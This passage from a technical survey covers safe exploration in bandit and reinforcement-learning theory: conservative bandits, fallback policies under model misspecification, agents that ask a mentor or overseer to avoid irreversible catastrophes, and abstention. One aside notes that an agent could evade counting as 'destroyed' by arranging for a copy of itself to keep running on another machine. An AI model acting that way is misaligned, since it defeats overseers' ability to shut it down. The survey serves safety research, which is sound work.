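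If the best action lies exactly at the limit, the agent never quite reaches it. The shortfall in each later round is of order 1/√T′, so the total regret is about T′ + T/√T′. This is lowest when T′ is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), which sets a minimum for the payoff itself in each round, describes a modification that achieves regret of order √T log T in Amani and colleagues' setting.

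Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, found that Thompson sampling, which randomises its choices, enlarged the safe set more effectively than optimistic rules did. Their algorithm's regret bound matches the one for Thompson sampling without constraints. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) presents a method with regret of order √(d³T) over T rounds in d dimensions and no violations if the agent knows a safe action. If it doesn't, the limit is enforced only softly, so some violations can occur.

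Some initial loss is unavoidable. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) proves this for an agent with a quantum form of feedback. If the safe action leaves a slack of Γ below the limit, regret can be at least of order min{T, 1/Γ} times the safe action's shortfall, even if the agent knows Γ. With a slack of 0.001, the agent may lose as much as it would by repeating the safe action about 1,000 times.

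In Amani and colleagues' problem, the zero action is both the safe start and the max-min action, because any other action might have a positive loss. But the limit applies to the load, not the payoff, so the agent can respect it in every round and still earn less than the max-min value while it explores.

These limits also apply to averages. If an action's cost is normally distributed with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it exceeds a limit of 1 in 16 per cent of rounds. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the actual cost instead. To exceed the limit in only 1 per cent of rounds, the agent would have to keep the mean below about 0.77.

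### Returning to an earlier policy

All these safety tests depend on assumptions about the payoffs, and a wrong model can also mislead an agent that uses no test. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) give an example in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*. The agent sees a number x between 0 and 1 before each choice. Action 1 pays 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always pays 0.5. The best policy chooses action 1 when x is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise, for an average payoff of 0.75. The agent wrongly assumes that payoffs are linear in x.

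With data from the whole range, the best-fitting line for action 1 is 1.5x − 0.25. It crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the agent finds the right policy even though its model is wrong. But it then takes action 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where the reward is always 1. The next fitted line is nearly flat at 1, so the agent takes action 1 everywhere and its average reward falls to about 0.5. This gives it data from the whole range again, and the cycle repeats. Lanzani's central bank switches policies for a similar reason.

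Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, works in epochs that double in length. After each epoch it fits a new model and computes a lower bound on what the epoch's policy earns:

average payoff in the epoch − √[ln(m²/δ)/(2N)],

where m is the number of the epoch, N its length and δ a confidence parameter. With an average of 0.70 over 1,024 rounds, m = 10 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.63. At intervals, the algorithm checks whether its total payoff is at least t times the best lower bound so far, minus an allowance for chance and for the normal cost of learning. If the total is too low, the model must be wrong. The algorithm then returns to the policy with the highest lower bound and keeps it forever.

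With K actions and a best available model whose typical error is √B, the wrong model adds at most about √(KB) to regret per round. For four actions and an error of 0.01, that is about 0.02, ignoring constants. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that for some problems, algorithms that choose actions through such a model can't do better. In 50 simulations of the example, Safe-FALCON detected the problem some time after epoch 12 (about 4,000 rounds), and its regret then stayed constant instead of rising.

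The fallback is a max-min choice among the policies the agent has already tried, so its value depends on what the agent has learned and may be far from the max-min value of the original problem. The test responds to low payoffs, so unlike Lanzani's rule, it doesn't make the agent give up a profitable policy just because the model fits badly. But Safe-FALCON assumes that x and the payoffs follow a fixed distribution, so if the environment changes later, the permanent fallback can become a bad choice.

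Later work has clarified how much model error an agent can tolerate. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent with a linear model in d dimensions can learn efficiently if the model's error is below about Δ/√d, but not if it is above, where Δ is the smallest payoff gap between the best action and any other. For d = 25 and a gap of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.02, ignoring logarithms. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) derives regret bounds with an added error term for a broader family of algorithms that fit models to past data. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) finds that LinUCB, a popular algorithm, may never settle on a policy when its model is wrong, which can also invalidate later statistical analysis of the data.

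### Rare catastrophes and an overseer

Ordinary regret bounds become useless when a rare mistake is extremely harmful, because they grow in proportion to the range of payoffs. If a catastrophe lowers the payoff by a million, Exp3's bound of 476 for three actions and 10,000 rounds becomes 476 million. The agent can do better if it can submit an action to an overseer, who reports the action's payoff and risk without letting the action take effect. The agent earns nothing in such a round, so it can't consult the overseer every time.

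A simple rule is to ask about an action with a probability equal to its expected loss from a catastrophe divided by z, the largest such loss the agent will accept in a round. Suppose z is 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 1 million. If an action has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing one, its expected loss is 0.1 and the agent asks 1 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 and the agent always asks. If some action carries no risk, and the agent's risk estimates are never too low and not much too high overall, combining this rule with Exp3 can keep both regret and the number of requests over T rounds to order T^(5/6), however large the loss from a catastrophe. Over a million rounds, that is about 100,000 requests, ignoring constants.

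Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the risk estimates and treat catastrophes as irreparable. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in each of 10,000 rounds has a total regret of only 100 when regret is added up in the usual way, but it has almost no chance of surviving. They therefore multiply the chances of avoiding disaster in each round instead of adding payoffs. The benchmark is a mentor who shows the agent what to do when asked. Without the mentor, the max-min value is 0, since any untried action might be fatal. An agent that asks in every round secures the mentor's chance of survival.

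The agent can ask less often only if it can transfer the mentor's advice to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even then, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor could always avoid one. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes, both the agent's shortfall from the mentor's chance of survival and its rate of asking tend to zero. The agent could learn a rule such as "brake when the distance falls below some threshold" if the distances come from distributions that are not too concentrated, but not if an adversary picks every distance, because the adversary can keep choosing distances close to the threshold.

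## 2012–2026: safe exploration in reinforcement learning and mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent is in a room where every round pays 0.5. A one-way door leads to a second room, which pays either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and the agent doesn't know which. The max-min value is 0.5, because staying guarantees 0.5 and the second room may pay 0.

If the agent enters at some point with probability p, its expected long-run average is 0.5(1 − p) when the door is bad and 0.5(1 + p) when it is good. The first figure stays within ε of 0.5 only if p is at most 2ε. With a good door, the agent then averages at most 0.5 + ε per round, at least 0.5 − ε less than the 1 it could have had. For ε = 0.05, it enters with probability at most 0.1 and averages at most 0.55. Lanzani's definition of safety is stricter because the floor must hold with probability one. Under that definition,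 the agent cannot enter at all if ε is below 0.5.

A cleverer learning method would not help, because the agent's payoff in the first room is 0.5 every round whether the door is good or bad. Any rule must therefore enter with the same probability, p, in both cases. The expected loss is p/2 a round if the door is bad and (1 − p)/2 if it is good. These add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Entering a bad door lowers the payoff in every later round, whereas a bad action in a bandit problem affects only the round in which it is tried.

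Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a similar problem "Heaven or Hell". In their version there is no safe room, and the agent must choose between two doors. They sort the ways around the problem into three groups, which assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning rely on the first approach.

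### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent explore only states from which it can probably return. Their examples are a skier who avoids a valley without a lift and a Mars rover that could slide into a crater and get stuck. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time could get home with probability at least δ by switching to a return policy.

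The agent needs a single return policy that works in every environment it considers possible. Suppose the way back runs either left or right, with equal probability, and the wrong turn is fatal. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that doesn't know the direction gets home only half the time. Planning with an average of the possible environments is also a mistake. If a path is permanently blocked with probability 0.5, each attempt to pass in the averaged model succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so the agent would wrongly expect to get through eventually if it kept trying.

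Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. They therefore test policies with a lower bound on the chance of getting home, computed from the averaged model with a penalty for uncertain transitions. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies fail. In one of their grid worlds, the method counts a move's 20 per cent chance of stranding the agent as 40 per cent.

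They tested the method on real elevation data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. A simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, and it explored for 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty about the terrain removed (fall in entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safety rule helped the agent learn, since most of what it was trying to observe lay in places from which it could return. In the door example, the rule hurts the agent. With δ close to 1, it almost entirely forbids going through the door, even if the agent knows that the second room has a payoff of 1, because the rule considers only whether the agent can return, not the payoffs in the two rooms.

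The method also requires a prior belief that lets the agent judge places before it visits them. The rover had rough height data from orbit and could measure nearby heights from a distance. Since δ is a probability under the agent's own belief, a wrong belief can make the guarantee worthless.

Being able to return from a place is of little use if the place itself is dangerous, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires the agent to take only safe steps and always be able to return. On a simulated 120-by-70-metre patch of Martian terrain, its algorithm explored more than 80 per cent of the area that the rover could safely reach. A version that did not require the rover to be able to return soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target.

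### Limits on a separate cost

Moldovan and Abbeel's final step is to solve a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. In the usual form, the agent maximises its expected total reward over an episode of H rounds, subject to

E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ C,

where cₜ is the cost in round t and C is the budget.

A cost limit and a payoff floor protect against different things. If the bad room damages nothing, its cost is zero, so an agent under a cost limit may enter it and earn 0 forever, which a payoff floor would prevent. But a delivery robot rewarded only for delivering parcels could meet any payoff floor and still knock people over. Treating low reward as the cost turns a payoff floor into a cost limit, which is roughly what conservative bandits do when they must earn a share of a baseline's payoff.

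An agent that must never exceed an unknown limit needs to know a lot in advance. Plaut and colleagues examined two algorithms for such agents, from 2021 and 2024. Both assume that the agent already knows a policy that stays strictly within the limit, that it observes the costs, and that it regularly returns to the start.

The gap between the known policy's cost and the limit determines how much the agent may explore. Suppose the limit is 0.2 per episode, the known policy costs 0.1 and an untried policy costs at most 1. The agent can use the untried policy in a share q of episodes if

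0.1(1 − q) + q ≤ 0.2,

so q can be up to 11 per cent. If the known policy costs 0.19, q can be only 1.2 per cent. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that the resulting bounds typically grow in inverse proportion to this gap. The calculation also depends on the cost of a bad episode being limited. Behind a one-way door it would not be, unless someone let the agent out at the end of each episode.

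### Agents that must try everything

A weaker demand is that the agent eventually act optimally from wherever it has ended up. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter called this asymptotic optimality in 2011. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest expected discounted payoff available after history hₜ, and V(hₜ) the agent's own. The strong version requires

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability one,

in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. In the weak version, only the average of the gap over time has to vanish.

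In the door example, this standard gives the opposite result to safety. An agent stuck in the bad room counts as optimal, because nothing it could do there would earn more than 0, while an agent that stays outside forever fails, because a good door would have yielded 1. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues reject the standard for high-stakes uses.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that meeting the standard of asymptotic optimality is dangerous in itself. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, such as the agent's destruction, E either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability one. E is accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause E with at least some fixed positive probability. They call an agent incapacitated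 when its destruction has become inaccessible. They prove nearly the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but the situation must recur in a positive share of rounds.

The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects never approach the maximum payoff forever. It then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only 99 times, although the situation for trying it keeps recurring.
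2. There is a computable environment that looks exactly like the true one until the 100th trial and then pays the maximum forever.
3. In that environment, the agent would keep passing up the maximum, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
4. The agent must therefore try every plan again and again without end, including those that might destroy it.

If each trial of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 trials, and that chance tends to 0 as the trials continue. The assumption about heaven matters because an agent that had reached a heaven could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues report that all known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

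They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. If it meant that all later rewards were 0, for instance, an agent would count as destroyed even if it had arranged for a copy of itself to continue on another machine. The theorem holds for any definition, since it covers every event.

It is less clear that incapacity is always bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost a great deal if it can no longer destroy itself. But this could also happen because someone fenced off every cliff, and the theorem doesn't distinguish that from locking the agent up. The theorem also doesn't give a time by which the agent must become incapacitated, so it might do useful work for a very long time before then.

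The easiest way to escape the theorem is to stop requiring the agent to be optimal in worlds where the 100th jump off a cliff leads to paradise. Bayesian agents often give up on such worlds by themselves, as another example by Cohen and colleagues shows. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that this round never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If a trial in round 100 still pays 0, the probability that action 1 will never pay rises to about 99 per cent. Another trial would then lower the agent's expected payoff to at most 0.46, so it stops exploring, even though action 1 may still start to pay.

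Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control in about 7 per cent of steps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own it can still walk into a trap if it has drawn the wrong conclusions from what it has seen.

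### Assuming the worst among plausible models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make the agent's own choices safe as well. Their agent starts with a prior over a countable set of environments, and its designers fix a level of pessimism β between 0 and 1. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the environments by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
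2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the environments it has kept.
3. It draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and works out what following the mentor would earn.
4. If this exceeds the worst-case payoff from step 2 by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case payoff is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

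Step 2 is a max-min choice over a set that changes with the evidence, as in Epstein and Schneider's model. In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor tends to zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is simple enough to compute, the agent considers a "doomsday" environment, which is identical to the true one until E happens and pays 0 forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two environments predict the same data equally well, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the doomsday environment in its set, where causing E is worth nothing. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

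(1 − β) / (prior probability of the doomsday environment).

The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the doomsday environment has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred million.

The agent is as wary of unprecedented successes as of unprecedented disasters, because it cannot tell them apart. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to enter the one-way door. If the mentor never entered either, the agent would earn 0.5 forever and still meet the standard, even if the door were good.

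Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor in familiar situations. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism.

The performance guarantees hold only in the limit, and the calculations are infeasible for all but very simple sets of environments. The true environment must also be in the set. Lanzani's agent is built for the case where every model is wrong, but it assumes that actions have no lasting effects.

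### What an adviser's choices reveal

An agent can tell a good door from a bad one by watching an adviser whose actions depend on which it is. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, used this to prove a regret bound for environments with traps. Her agent may delegate any round to an adviser, who acts in its place. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it assigns a probability greater than ε to some action that is best in the long run.

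Suppose ε is 0.1. If the door is good, a sane adviser enters with a probability of more than 0.1 each time the agent delegates, so the agent waits fewer than ten delegations on average. If the door is bad, the adviser never enters. After 44 delegations without an entry, an agent that began with equal odds assigns a probability of less than 1 per cent to the door being good.

A sane adviser may still be a poor one, so Kosoy's agent learns for itself instead of just copying the adviser. In an ordinary bandit problem, for example, every action is safe, so even an adviser who acts at random can be sane. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser, and it drops any that become very improbable. At regular intervals it picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis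 allows the adviser to take that action. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser.

With a discount factor γ, the agent looks about T = 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. Kosoy bounds the total regret against the best policy by order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations by order T^(1/4). For a horizon of a million rounds, the regret bound is about 32,000 and the delegation bound about 32, ignoring all other factors. But both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses N at least as fast as N^(3/2). For ten hypotheses this is a factor of about 32, which raises the regret bound to about a million, the same as the number of rounds. The bounds also require finite numbers of states and actions.

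### Help when no situation occurs twice

In many problems the agent never meets exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to similar ones. If it asks for advice too rarely, the result is disastrous in the worst case. The 2024 proof by Plaut and colleagues shows how tiny risks add up.

Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The proof divides this range into many short sections. In each section one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent cannot infer from one section which action is safe in another. The mentor always knows which action is safe. Suppose there are 100,000 sections and ten million rounds, and a wrong action carries a risk of at most five in a million. An agent that asks 10,000 questions must guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong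 guess carries an average risk of 2.5 in a million, so the risks over the whole game add up to about 11. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 100 per cent for the mentor.

The agent can avoid this result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the idea from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent follows the prediction, and otherwise it asks for help. It also asks at random from time to time to improve the predictions.

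If n numbers describe a situation, the agent sets the limit for "close enough" at T^(−1/(n+1)). For n = 1 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent wrongly predicts the mentor about T^(1/4), or 32, times.
2. Each mistake happens within a distance of 1/1,000 of a situation where the mentor did choose the same action. It therefore changes the chances of what comes next by about 1/1,000.
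3. Over the whole game, the mistakes have a total chance of about 0.03 of leading the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone.
4. Even if everything after such a detour is lost, the expected regret is only about 0.03 × 1,000,000, or 32,000.

In general, the regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues measure regret by starting the mentor and the agent in the same state and letting each choose its own actions. An agent that enters the bad room while the mentor stays outside therefore adds to its regret in every later round, whereas asymptotic optimality would not count those losses.

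The bounds get worse quickly as situations become more complex:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Questions per round over a million rounds | Rounds before the agent asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, but even ten numbers describe very little of a camera image. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It is slow to compute and needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and recognising unfamiliar inputs is still a major unsolved problem. They suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

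Plaut and colleagues also use a lower benchmark than Kosoy. Her agent's performance approaches that of the best policy, provided the adviser sometimes shows it the right action, while their agent's performance approaches only the mentor's. If the mentor never goes through a door that leads to a high payoff, the agent stays outside too, and it has no regret because regret is measured against the mentor.

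A person can also help an agent after it makes a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) consider a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table and needs a person to put it back. Their agents learn to recognise and avoid such states, and to call for help if they enter one. In simulated control tasks, the agents needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods. This approach suits laboratory training, where someone can retrieve the object, but it cannot help with harm that nobody can repair.

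### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a payoff of 0, or commits by following a policy it already has. Committing gives a payoff of at most 1, with no limit on losses. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance as inputs become less familiar. Abstaining is the max-min action because committing on an unfamiliar input could be disastrous.

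They prove that caution is necessary when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the familiar infinite. In that case, an algorithm that always commits in the first round, as ordinary bandit algorithms do when they try each action once, can have infinite expected regret.

Their second theorem shows that caution sometimes doesn't help. If the game lasts T rounds and every input lies at distance T, committing may either gain 1 every time or lose LT − 1 every time. A single trial in the bad case loses about as much as the agent would miss by never committing in the good case, so regret must grow in proportion to T. The problem resembles the one-way door, except that the harm comes as one large loss instead of endless small ones.

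Between these extremes, their algorithm learns only from mistakes it can afford. It always abstains on inputs farther than about ln T from the familiar, which is 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the rest into small cells and commits in each one until the payoffs show that committing there is harmful. If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution in n dimensions, the expected regret is of order

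(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the payoffs. The last term is the price of ignoring unfamiliar inputs, some of which may have been profitable. For any fixed distribution the average regret tends to zero, so the agent's expected average payoff eventually comes close to 0 or better.

But even for n = 1, with L + σ² = 1 and no far-off inputs, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds. Until then, it guarantees no more than an agent that always abstains could achieve. The algorithm also needs L and σ as inputs, and individual losses inside the trusted region can reach about L ln T.

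Liaw and Plaut point out that any loss in their model can be recovered if the horizon is long enough. An agent that loses a million cannot earn it back in 10,000 rounds, but it may in a billion. By contrast, an agent that enters the bad room can never recover what it loses.
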